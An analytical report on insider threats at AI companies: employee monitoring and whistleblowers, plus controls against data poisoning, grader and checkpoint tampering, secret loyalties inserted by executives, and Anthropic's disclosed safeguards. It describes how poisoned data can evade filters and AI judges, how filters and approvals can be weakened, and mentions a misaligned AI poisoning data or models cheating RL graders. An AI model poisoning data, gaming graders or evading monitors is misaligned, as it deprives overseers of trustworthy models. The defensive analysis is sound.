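All these figures come from work very unlike AI research. Many of the field studies took place in call centers, and in one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. AI researchers have more autonomy to lose than the people in these studies, and most could find another job more easily, so their stress might rise by more than the average, or they might leave.

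### Why monitored staff may break more rules

The positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behavior is a problem for anyone who wants monitoring to prevent misconduct. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies with similar findings. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly.

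A survey can't show whether monitoring or misbehavior came first, since employers may install monitoring where people already misbehave. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would be working under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a task. The half who expected surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of agency. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior, and so felt less bound by their own standards. Fair treatment weakened the effect, with monitored participants cheating less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward.

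Their summary in *Harvard Business Review* gives no effect sizes, but the 0.09 from Siegel and colleagues is a rough guide. That figure is not wholly independent support, since one of its 11 samples comes from the team that wrote the summary. The behavior is also mostly mild. Thiel told Brink News that "deviance" in this research ranges from sabotage and theft to being late for work.

This evidence suggests that r, the share of risk that a control removes in the inequality for proportionate controls, could be smaller than a company expects, though it doesn't show that monitoring turns researchers into saboteurs. Someone who feels like a suspect may stop reporting mistakes or start looking for ways around the rules. Most saboteurs in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite had a bad experience at work beforehand, and an intrusive search could be one. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring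 can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, where detection leads to a prompt response. A narrow alert for a swapped checkpoint is more like that case than like recording someone's screen all day.

### Whistleblowers look like insiders

Employees are usually the first to see a dangerous model at an AI company. If the company ignores their concerns, they may need to tell a regulator. A careful employee would gather evidence first, which could mean opening other teams' documents, copying files and writing to a lawyer. Monitoring software looks for much the same behavior to detect theft.

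Suppose that in a company of 1,000 employees, five collect documents for a safety complaint each year and one steals secrets every ten years. These rates are invented. A detector that flags 90% of each group would flag 45 potential whistleblowers and 0.9 thieves per decade, or 50 potential whistleblowers for every thief. Even if the company never punishes a whistleblower, employees who know about the detector may decide not to report safety concerns.

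California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish or silence them for reporting, with reasonable cause, either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

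The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee later sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

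SB 53's whistleblower protections have significant gaps. An engineer who works on data storage and notices a dangerous result may not count as a covered employee. The law also does not protect reports to journalists or reports about serious harms below its threshold. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap because it covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law, but much dangerous conduct in AI development may be legal.

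SB 53 also doesn't specify what the company may monitor. An anonymous reporting form on the company's network is not anonymous if the security team can look up who opened the page. The simplest solution is for an outside firm to run the reporting channel and for the company to keep visits to it out of its logs as far as it can, along with correspondence with lawyers and regulators. Even then, the details in a report could narrow down who wrote it, for example if it describes a meeting that only four people attended.

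### Leak investigations and the case for secrecy

AI companies investigate leaks by their staff. In February 2025, Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for leaking confidential information and expected to dismiss more. The leaks included remarks from internal meetings. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When an article about the company appeared, staff gave the text to the chatbot, which had access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It then suggested where the information might have come from and who had had access to it.

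Neither report shows that the company was looking for people who had raised safety concerns, but the tool that The Information described would work just as well for finding them. If an investigator used to need weeks to read the messages of 50 people, the company had a practical reason to reserve such searches for serious cases. That reason disappears when software can do the search in minutes.

It can be hard to tell whether a company dismissed a researcher for leaking information or for raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had cited a memo in which he warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for his security concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence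 is in the company's files.

AI companies have good reasons to guard their secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, and had a colleague scan his badge in the US while he was in China. Such theft would be much easier at a company that did not monitor file transfers at all.

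Companies also have a legal reason to watch for leaks. US courts protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may find it harder to sue a thief later. A leaked document can do harm even if the leaker meant well, for example if it explains how to get around a model's safeguards.

These arguments support protecting particular secrets, such as weights, training methods and unpatched weaknesses. They don't justify searching everyone's messages because an executive's remarks at a staff meeting reached a newspaper. US trade secret law makes this kind of distinction by giving immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

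A company could adopt a similar rule for its monitoring. Before searching for the source of a leak, investigators would have to state which secret they are protecting and get approval from someone outside the chain of command the leak embarrassed. If the leak turns out to be a safety report, they would have to stop and pass it to whoever handles those reports.

### Watching systems more than people

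A company can reduce most of these harms through how it designs its monitoring, and the most useful step is to start from what it wants to protect. A program that checks the release dataset for unexplained changes doesn't need information about who is unhappy, who works at night, or who has been writing to a lawyer. It produces no reports on researchers who haven't changed the dataset.

When the program does raise an alert, the analyst can usually begin without a name:

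1. The monitoring system replaces each username with a code. A separate team holds the key that links codes to names.
2. The analyst examines the changed file and the records around it.
3. If the analyst has a question, the system forwards it to the person behind the code and returns the answer, still without a name.
4. If the change looks like tampering, two people from different departments, neither of them the researcher's manager, have to agree in writing to reveal the name.
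5. The system records the decision, and the company tells the researcher about it as soon as this can't harm the investigation.

The detector in the earlier example produced about 120 false flags a year. If analysts could close 90% of them using the files and anonymous answers, only about 12 innocent people a year would have their names revealed. In urgent cases, the system can act before anyone is identified, for example by pausing the deletion of a folder of checkpoints.

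Replacing names with codes works less well in small teams. If only three people work on a grader, the analyst can probably guess who changed it. Ordinary version histories also show authors' names, so the analyst needs a view that hides them. Under the GDPR, coded records remain personal data because somebody holds the key. Each person's code also has to stay the same for a while. Société Générale missed Kerviel's unauthorized trades partly because nobody connected the many alerts he caused, and a company that issued new codes every day would have the same problem.

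It is less clear whether people prefer to be monitored by software or by humans. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* that people accept tracking more readily when only technology does it. But *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digitally managed work, cites experiments in which algorithmic surveillance reduced people's sense of autonomy more than equivalent human surveillance did, especially when its purpose was to evaluate them. Both findings are compatible with software that checks files and leaves judgments about researchers to humans, but they count against software that gives each researcher a suspicion score.

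Short retention limits what anyone can do with the records later, including a future manager with a grudge. It can't be equally short for everything:

| Record | Reasonable retention | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to release data, graders and checkpoints | As long as the model is in use | Tampering may come to light very late |
| Logins and file access | About a year | By ByteDance's dates, Tian's sabotage went on for about two months, and a more careful insider could take longer |
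| Alerts that analysts closed as innocent | About a year, under the code only | A pattern may appear over time |
| Content of messages | No collection for routine monitoring | The harm to staff is large and the benefit small |

These periods are judgment calls, and a company in Europe would have to justify each one in its impact assessment. Ordinary business systems will still store messages, but the rule would stop the security team from searching them without a specific reason.

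Researchers also need a way to challenge what the company does with a flag. The Grand Chamber held that an employee under monitoring must have access to a court, but a lawsuit takes years, and Bărbulescu waited ten. An outside arbitrator with a security clearance from the company would be faster, and could see the logs, hear the researcher and overturn a suspension within a few weeks. Keeping the researcher on full pay until the decision would give the company a reason to hurry. A suspended researcher has done no more to forfeit their pay than nuclear staff removed for medical reasons, who have similar protection.

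The same rules have to cover executives. An executive can do more damage than a junior researcher and is also most likely to want to know who complained. At the banks, even supervisors broke the messaging rules. An AI company could send alerts about executives to a committee of the board and bar executives from approving the release of any name in a case that concerns them. If it also published how many names it revealed each year, and how many belonged to senior staff, researchers could see whether the monitoring covered senior staff in practice.

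## Proposed controls for training data, code and checkpoints

Software that monitors files more than people needs a trustworthy record of what each file should contain. Two proposals describe how an AI company could create and protect such records. RAND wrote the older one to prevent the theft of model weights, and people in AI security still use its security levels to describe a company's defenses. Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* to prevent tampering.

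### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. It sorted their advice into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level lists the measures that would probably stop attackers of a given strength, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
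|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | None specifically, because the threat model leaves insiders out |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two approvers for sensitive code, caps on access, and extensive screening every six months |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | A 24-hour wait before sensitive code changes, logs that the hardware makes uneditable, and a reliability program like the one for US nuclear personnel |
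| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody may work with the system alone |

The SL3 caps depend on the kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts disagreed most about the measures in SL4 and SL5 that would slow research. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

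RAND left tampering out of its scope, and some of its measures do little against it. One option at SL3 is a server that accepts any code and data from approved researchers but returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But the limit doesn't apply to data sent into the server, which is how an insider would deliver poisoned documents. The poison in the 250-document study came to less than two megabytes.

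Other measures would help against both threats. The 24-hour wait gives colleagues time to notice and block a malicious change, even if an attacker controls two employees' computers and uses one to approve what the other proposed. RAND also insists that nobody should be able to bypass the second approver, whether through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. These rules protect the code that guards the weights, so a company would have to extend them to datasets and graders.

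*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later work by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposed a national program against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied five similar levels to research know-how, but again focused on disclosure.

The most detailed plan for the top level is a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It makes integrity an explicit goal and treats training data as something to protect. The company must hold outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoning, and people must review whatever the software flags. The company must also record which version of the detector screened each dataset, so that it can rescreen old data when detectors improve.

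Thiergart and colleagues also sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, with more vetting and monitoring at each. They would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. This is less frequent than the six months RAND proposes for SL3, but they add continuous monitoring. They doubt that private vetting is adequate against the strongest states, and they say that no available detector reliably finds poison planted by a sophisticated attacker. The staging area can also miss examples that an employee writes or edits inside the network, because these need not pass through it.

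### Keeping a dataset's history

Banerjee and Aarne address that gap more directly. They recommend write-once-read-many storage, which accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. A researcher correcting a dataset has to save a new version beside the old one, so anyone can compare the two. The command that erased 89 terabytes in Beijing would have failed on this kind of storage. But a company sometimes has to delete data, for example under privacy law, so somebody needs the power to destroy files, and using that power should require a second person too.

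Even with write-once storage, a researcher could save a poisoned version of a dataset and train on it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more than one person to authorize any change to a dataset. The training system should enforce this by loading only versions that have the approvals, much as Google's software starts only reviewed programs.

An approver can't read 40,000 examples, so it helps to know how the dataset came about. Banerjee and Aarne want the company to log every filter and other transformation that it applies to the data. If the log also stores a hash, or fingerprint, of the file at each stage, it might read:

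1. The company collects raw web pages. The file has hash A.
2. Version 12 of the spam filter processes A. The result has hash B.
3. Another program removes duplicates from B. The result, with hash C, goes into training.

Months later, an investigator can run version 12 of the filter on the raw pages again. If somebody added 250 documents after the filter first ran, the new output won't contain them, so comparing it with the stored file will identify them. This works as long as the filter gives the same output each time, which most simple filters do. It won't help if the poisoned documents were already in the raw pages.

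The company has to rely on records of where raw data came from. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing the web address and date of each page, and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example. If two models derive from the same base model, one can pass a hidden trait to the other through data that appears unrelated to the trait. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A human approver is unlikely to do better by reading such data, so the most useful clue may be who supplied it.

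### Protecting the filters

An insider could also replace a filter or make it less accurate. Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to approve any update to a filter, and testing filters with canaries, which are known-bad samples that a working filter should catch. If a filter normally catches 99% of bad documents and the company plants 200 canaries, about 2 should get through. If 20 get through, somebody may have weakened the filter, or an update may have accidentally broken it.

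The canaries have to stay secret from the people who maintain the filter. Otherwise an insider could make the filter catch every canary and still let their own documents through. A separate team should choose the canaries, change them often and, before training starts, remove any that the filter missed. Even then, canaries test only for kinds of poison the company already knows about.

Banerjee and Aarne would also split knowledge of the filters among teams. One team might work on spam and another on messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and neither would know how the other's filter works. An insider on the spam team could write documents that pass the spam filter, but would have to guess how to pass the other one. The company could still let both teams see how many documents each filter removes, which they need to know to spot mistakes.

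### Hashes and signatures for checkpoints

Hashes work for model weights too. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a company can detect changes to terabytes of weights by comparing a few dozen characters.

The hash also needs protection, because a person who can replace both the model and the stored hash will pass the check. To prevent this, an authorized person uses a secret key to digitally sign a record of the finished model's hash, training data, settings and test results. Before a server loads the model, it recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If either is wrong, it doesn't load the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the hash check periodically while the model is in use. They consider signed checkpoints the most promising defense against someone swapping in a model trained elsewhere.

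This works because a finished model isn't supposed to change. During training, the weights change at every step:

new weights = old weights + update (which depends on the old weights, the batch of data and the settings)

Each training step changes the weights and therefore the hash, and nobody knows what the new hash should be until they have calculated the new weights. The company can still sign each checkpoint when it saves it, then check the signature before resuming training from that file. This check shows whether somebody altered the file in storage, but not whether somebody interfered with the calculation between two checkpoints.

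To check the calculation, an auditor would have to repeat it and get exactly the same weights, which is usually impossible today, partly because of rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Thousands of chips working together don't always add numbers in the same order, so the weights in two runs increasingly differ even when nobody has tampered with either run. Even a difference in the last digit of one weight gives an entirely different hash.

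Banerjee and Aarne call for research into making training exactly reproducible. An auditor could then load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A match would show that nobody had made an unrecorded change in between. The check would miss a poisoned document in the recorded data, because the auditor would train on it too.

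The audit would need a lot of storage and computing. Take a model with 1 trillion weights, at two bytes each, that trains for 200,000 steps:

- One copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes.
- A copy after every step would take up 400,000 terabytes.
- A copy after every 1,000 steps would take up 400 terabytes.

The last option looks affordable, although real checkpoints also hold other data and can be several times larger. It divides the run into 200 segments. Repeating all of them would double the computing bill, but repeating 10 chosen at random would add 5%. Those 10 would give an auditor about a 90% chance of detecting tampering if 40 segments had been altered. The chance would be only 5% if one had been altered, because every later segment starts from the altered weights and reproduces correctly. Forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order would also tend to slow the original run.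 For now, signing saved checkpoints and logging what goes into the run seem like better value.

### What approvals cost, and tiers of access

Requiring a second person for everything would be expensive. Suppose a company has 300 researchers who each start five jobs a day, and each approval takes five minutes:

- 300 × 5 = 1,500 approvals a day
- 1,500 × 5 minutes = 125 hours a day
- 125 ÷ 8 ≈ 16 people working full time

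Those 16 people would spend nearly all their time approving experiments that never affect a released model, and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

Now suppose that only changes to the main training run, shared datasets and graders need approval, and that there are 60 of these a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take five hours. The company could spend half an hour on each instead, which would take 30 hours a day, the work of about four people. That is a quarter of the work of approving every job, and each important change would get six times as much review time.

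The sensible approach is therefore to set tiers of access according to what a job can change:

| Tier | What it covers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Jobs that can't write to shared data, graders or the main run | Logging only |
| Shared resources | Datasets, filters and graders that other people use | A second person approves; canaries test any filter change |
| Main run | Data mix, code, settings and checkpoints of a model headed for release | A second person who knows the run approves; the system signs the record |
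| Release | The model and system prompt that the public gets, and the signing keys | Two approvers from different teams, after a waiting period where possible |

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar division. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves," where only tested and signed code can run. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models work in confined environments with few privileges, where they can run code that has not been through full human review.

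Copying examples from an experiment into a shared dataset needs approval too, however harmless the experiment was. The main run needs an emergency override. If it crashes at 3 a.m., an engineer should be able to restart it from the last signed checkpoint without waking anyone for approval, because that restores an approved state. If the engineer also changes the data or the learning rate, that should trigger a review the next morning.

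### When the insider is a senior executive

All these controls are weakest against senior executives, who can override them or pressure the second approver. Banerjee and Aarne think executives would be most tempted if their company suddenly got far ahead of its competitors. A chief executive could then give a very capable model a secret loyalty and use it to influence politics. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes this in fiction. There is no public evidence that any executive has done it.

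An easy first step is to remove executives' write access. A chief executive rarely needs to edit a dataset or replace a checkpoint, so applying least privilege would barely affect their work. The executive would then have to ask an engineer to make any change, and the engineer could refuse or report the request. At SL4, RAND recommends giving employees clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. It also recommends giving the security team a veto over decisions that weaken security.

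Neither measure helps much if the executive can dismiss the security team or rewrite the policy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends security that holds up even against senior executives, and audits of models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. AI systems that help with research should refuse to insert such loyalties or help anyone get around security. This safeguard could matter a lot where AI writes most of the code, since an executive might otherwise use an AI system in place of a reluctant engineer. But it is only as reliable as the model's training, which the executive may also be able to influence.

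Cryptography can make an override harder. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting secret keys so that nobody can carry out a critical operation alone. If a release needs signatures from any three of five key holders, and only two of the five work for the company, no executive can release a model without persuading at least one outsider. Changing the list of key holders should also need three signatures, or an executive could replace the outsiders with allies. The outsiders would have to understand what they are signing and be available when the company wants to release. That is feasible for a few releases a month, but not for 60 dataset changes a day.

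The choice of outsiders is less obvious. Board members may owe their seats to the chief executive. Government agencies have relevant expertise, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only US agencies able to test models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. That branch has enormous leverage over AI companies and might want a loyal model itself. Private auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. Three of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments. A mix of outsiders, such as an auditor, an independent director and a former official, is probably safer than any one group.

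Regulators could also check these controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies describe their insider defenses mainly in confidential reports to regulators, because a public description could help an insider get around them.

These controls should have a limited aim, because an executive may legitimately decide that a model should avoid a subject or follow a particular editorial policy. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred. Approval rules can't settle which policies are acceptable, but they can make it much harder to change a model secretly, and subversion differs from an unpopular policy in being secret.

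### The main objections

Tiers remove much of the delay that these controls cause, but the controls would still hinder some researchers a lot. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so it would not meet SL3. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves. Both rules would slow people who examine models for backdoors. However, these restrictions are mostly meant to prevent theft. To prevent tampering, a company only has to make sure that these researchers work on a copy that can't replace the original. It could introduce that protection now, even if it considers the strictest controls on theft too burdensome.

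Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. Banerjee and Aarne admit that splitting up knowledge of the filters may make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system. RAND's caps on access involve a similar trade-off. If one employee in 1,000 were a saboteur (an invented figure), a group of 300 would have a 26% chance of including at least one, while a group of 20 would have a 2% chance. But the smaller group would have fewer people able to notice a colleague's tampering, and a foreign agency would have fewer people to identify and threaten. RAND recommends physically protecting them at SL5.

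A partial answer is to keep secret only what an attacker could use, such as the canaries and the filters' exact thresholds, and to let many employees see the filters' general design and the history of approvals. At least two people should understand each filter, and someone outside the filter teams, such as an internal auditor, should be able to inspect the whole system but not change it.

Approvers can also collude. A company can choose them from different teams, as well as assigning them at random and rotating them, since friends and people with the same grievance often work together. Requiring a second approver for the 60 important changes made each day would take another five hours. If one in 1,000 potential approvers were willing to collude, and they were unconnected, the chance that two randomly chosen approvers were both willing would fall to one in a million. A spy agency that had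 recruited several employees would have better odds, because those employees would be connected.

The 24-hour wait may protect against collusion better than a third or fourth approver, because anyone on the team can see the change and object during the wait, so conspirators have to fool everyone who looks. This works only if people look, which a company could encourage by sending each day's changes to the main run to everyone who works on it. When a change can't wait, the company can send the same list afterwards and keep a signed checkpoint ready in case the team has to undo the change.

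Neither proposal includes a trial showing how often its controls catch a determined insider. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which specialists try to poison a model on a replica of a company's training pipeline. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then lose these advantages round by round until the defenders could stop them. A company could begin with a small model and a few trusted employees. If those employees got poisoned examples past two approvers in an afternoon, the company would know to fix the approval process before adding more approvers.

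## What Anthropic discloses about controls on its staff

Anthropic has published several accounts of how it limits what its employees can do. Most of the controls it describes protect model weights from theft.

### Getting access to the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The levels come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls it added.

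A two-person rule probably affects researchers most. An employee who needs access to the weights has to:

1. Log in with a physical security key.
2. Give a reason.
3. Get a second person's approval at the time of the request.

The access then expires automatically. Anthropic explains the rule mainly as protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights with that account alone.

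Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection gives the security team time to notice someone copying them. In 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It also said it still needed to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but did not say how many there were.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls, including limits on devices and logins. Employees' devices run only approved software, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company collects its security logs centrally, and software searches them for anomalies.

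The security team also monitors servers and employees' devices, partly to catch malicious insiders. Anthropic describes this monitoring in a few sentences and doesn't say what it records, how long it keeps the records or who can search them, so outsiders can't judge whether the monitoring is proportionate.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. It defines them as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Espionage training is irrelevant to this definition, so an ordinary engineer with such access counts.

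Training changes the weights at every step, so on a plain reading the definition covers researchers who run training jobs. It also covers anyone who can use the two-person rule, because that rule grants temporary access. The rule may well stop some of these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 protects the weights from them.

The February report acknowledges that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." The 2025 policy gave a different reason for excluding states that specifically target Anthropic. The company expected tests to confirm that its model would not make those states much more dangerous.

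The exclusion used to be narrower. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included multi-party authorization, simulated insider attacks and a program to encourage staff to report insider risks. At that time, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On 14 May 2025, in the same month that ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a state:

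| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with no access to weights and no link to a state | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| A researcher with a grudge who can request access to weights | Not excluded | Excluded |
| A highly sophisticated researcher working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the researcher with a grudge resembles Tian Keyu, who interfered with a colleague's training jobs at ByteDance. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats."

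Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, that reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. An employee who loses standing access but can still request access remains a sophisticated insider under the definition, but has fewer chances to do harm, and each request leaves a record.

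Critics of the 2025 wording pointed out that the definition also seems to cover people outside Anthropic. Claude runs on cloud services owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If people at those companies have authorized access to systems that process the weights, hundreds of them appear to count as sophisticated insiders under the policy, even though some work for competitors.

One answer is that people allowed to run a model aren't thereby allowed to copy its weights to a new machine or use them without extensive logging, so doing either could still count as a security breach. Under the 2025 report, partners that host the models must also have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections and audit logs. These points make the exclusion less alarming, but they don't settle whom the policy is supposed to protect against.

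### A recommendation that reaches the chief executive

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations on insiders are much more ambitious than ASL-3. Version 3.4 (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to consider unauthorized changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone "up to and including the company's CEO."

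The recommendation applies only once AI can do the work of a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the recommendation and took the new policy to require security against insiders. That reading is too generous, because the Risk Report from the same month still excluded the insiders with the most access.

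Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. This is a serious argument about pauses, but it is weaker for insider controls. Requiring a second person to approve changes to a release dataset would take a few people's time and make the company's model more trustworthy, whatever its competitors did.

The May 2025 revision also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary policy. An Anthropic employee who defended version 3 in a personal post wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily think it was binding.

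### Copying weights and changing them

Anthropic doesn't explain how well each of its ten controls would work against an employee with legitimate access. Their descriptions suggest the following:

| Control | An insider who copies weights | An insider who changes data or training code |
|---|---|---|
| Second employee approves access to weights | Needs a colleague's approval | Needs it only if the change requires access to weights |
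| Limits on outgoing data | Has to copy slowly and may be noticed | No effect |
| Limits on where weights can be stored | Can't easily save them outside the company's systems | No effect |
| Approved software only | Can't run unapproved copying tools on a company laptop | Little effect, because ordinary work tools are enough |
| Security keys, approved devices, hourly logins and approved network locations (four controls) | Little effect, because the insider has all of these | Little effect, for the same reason |
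| Separate networks | Can reach fewer systems | Can reach fewer systems |
| Central logs with anomaly detection | May set off an alert | May set off an alert, if the logs cover the change |

Anthropic's most effective controls against copying offer little protection against tampering. For training code, that protection comes from code review. People review the large majority of nontrivial code that Anthropic uses directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code.

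An automated Claude reviewer also checks whether a proposed change does what its author says. This helps guard against an insider who describes sabotage as routine cleanup. But Anthropic says the review mostly applies to infrastructure, because researchers add their code to the main codebase less consistently.

The 2025 report also describes extra reviews for some changes, mandatory digital signatures and named teams that own critical code. These rules cover the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Neither these rules nor the February appendices on monitoring and weight security include a requirement that changes to training data be approved. The February report does consider data poisoning, but as something a misaligned AI model might do.

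Anthropic developed its strictest published controls on graders in response to honest mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment that scores the results. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the mistake Mallen and Greenblatt criticized it for. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month.

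During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for reasons including broken tasks and chances for the model to cheat. It reinstated them only after someone had fixed them, and each needed a new certification before entering another training run. Environments and their rewards now have to follow an agreed specification.

These rules should also make it harder for an insider to introduce a corrupted grader unnoticed, although Anthropic doesn't describe them as a safeguard against insiders. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training, much as staff at Société Générale cleared the alerts about Kerviel. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

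Anthropic has also checked a sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. In October 2026, it reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it no longer ran the check routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing.

Sampling a large dataset is a reasonable way to save effort, but a clean sample is weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor, because it can easily miss a few hundred bad examples. Sampling is much better at finding a general slant that affects thousands of examples.

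In a newer project, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model with another, but it would not detect a backdoor already in the approved weights. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless error.

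### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's most ambitious plan for monitoring its staff is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The company wants "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities." It would use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)." One stated purpose is to ensure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training.

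The target date is 1 January 2027. The goal had the same wording and date in May 2026 and was still open in the October version, and the update log up to October recorded no progress. The goal is headed "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state," so the company could count partial coverage as success. By contrast, the Responsible Scaling Policy lists achieving that state among the company's plans for when AI can automate research, which Anthropic considers plausible as early as the beginning of 2027. The company describes its roadmap goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

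The records could fill the largest gap in the published controls if "critical" activities include every change to a dataset, filter or grader. If the records cover only infrastructure and access to weights, they will protect much less against tampering. They would be useful even if the AI search worked badly, because investigators could consult them after an incident.

"Concerning behavior" could mean importing a checkpoint that matches no training run, or opening an unusual number of documents, as a whistleblower might. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient and promises protection from retaliation. To keep that promise, the company should exclude evidence of reporting from the searches. It should also publish, at least in general terms, what kinds of behavior the AI looks for.

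### The second Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it lists ten controls on the model weights, as the February report did, and still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats those controls cover. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can currently defend against such insiders. The report also describes incidents, which are more informative than the list of controls.

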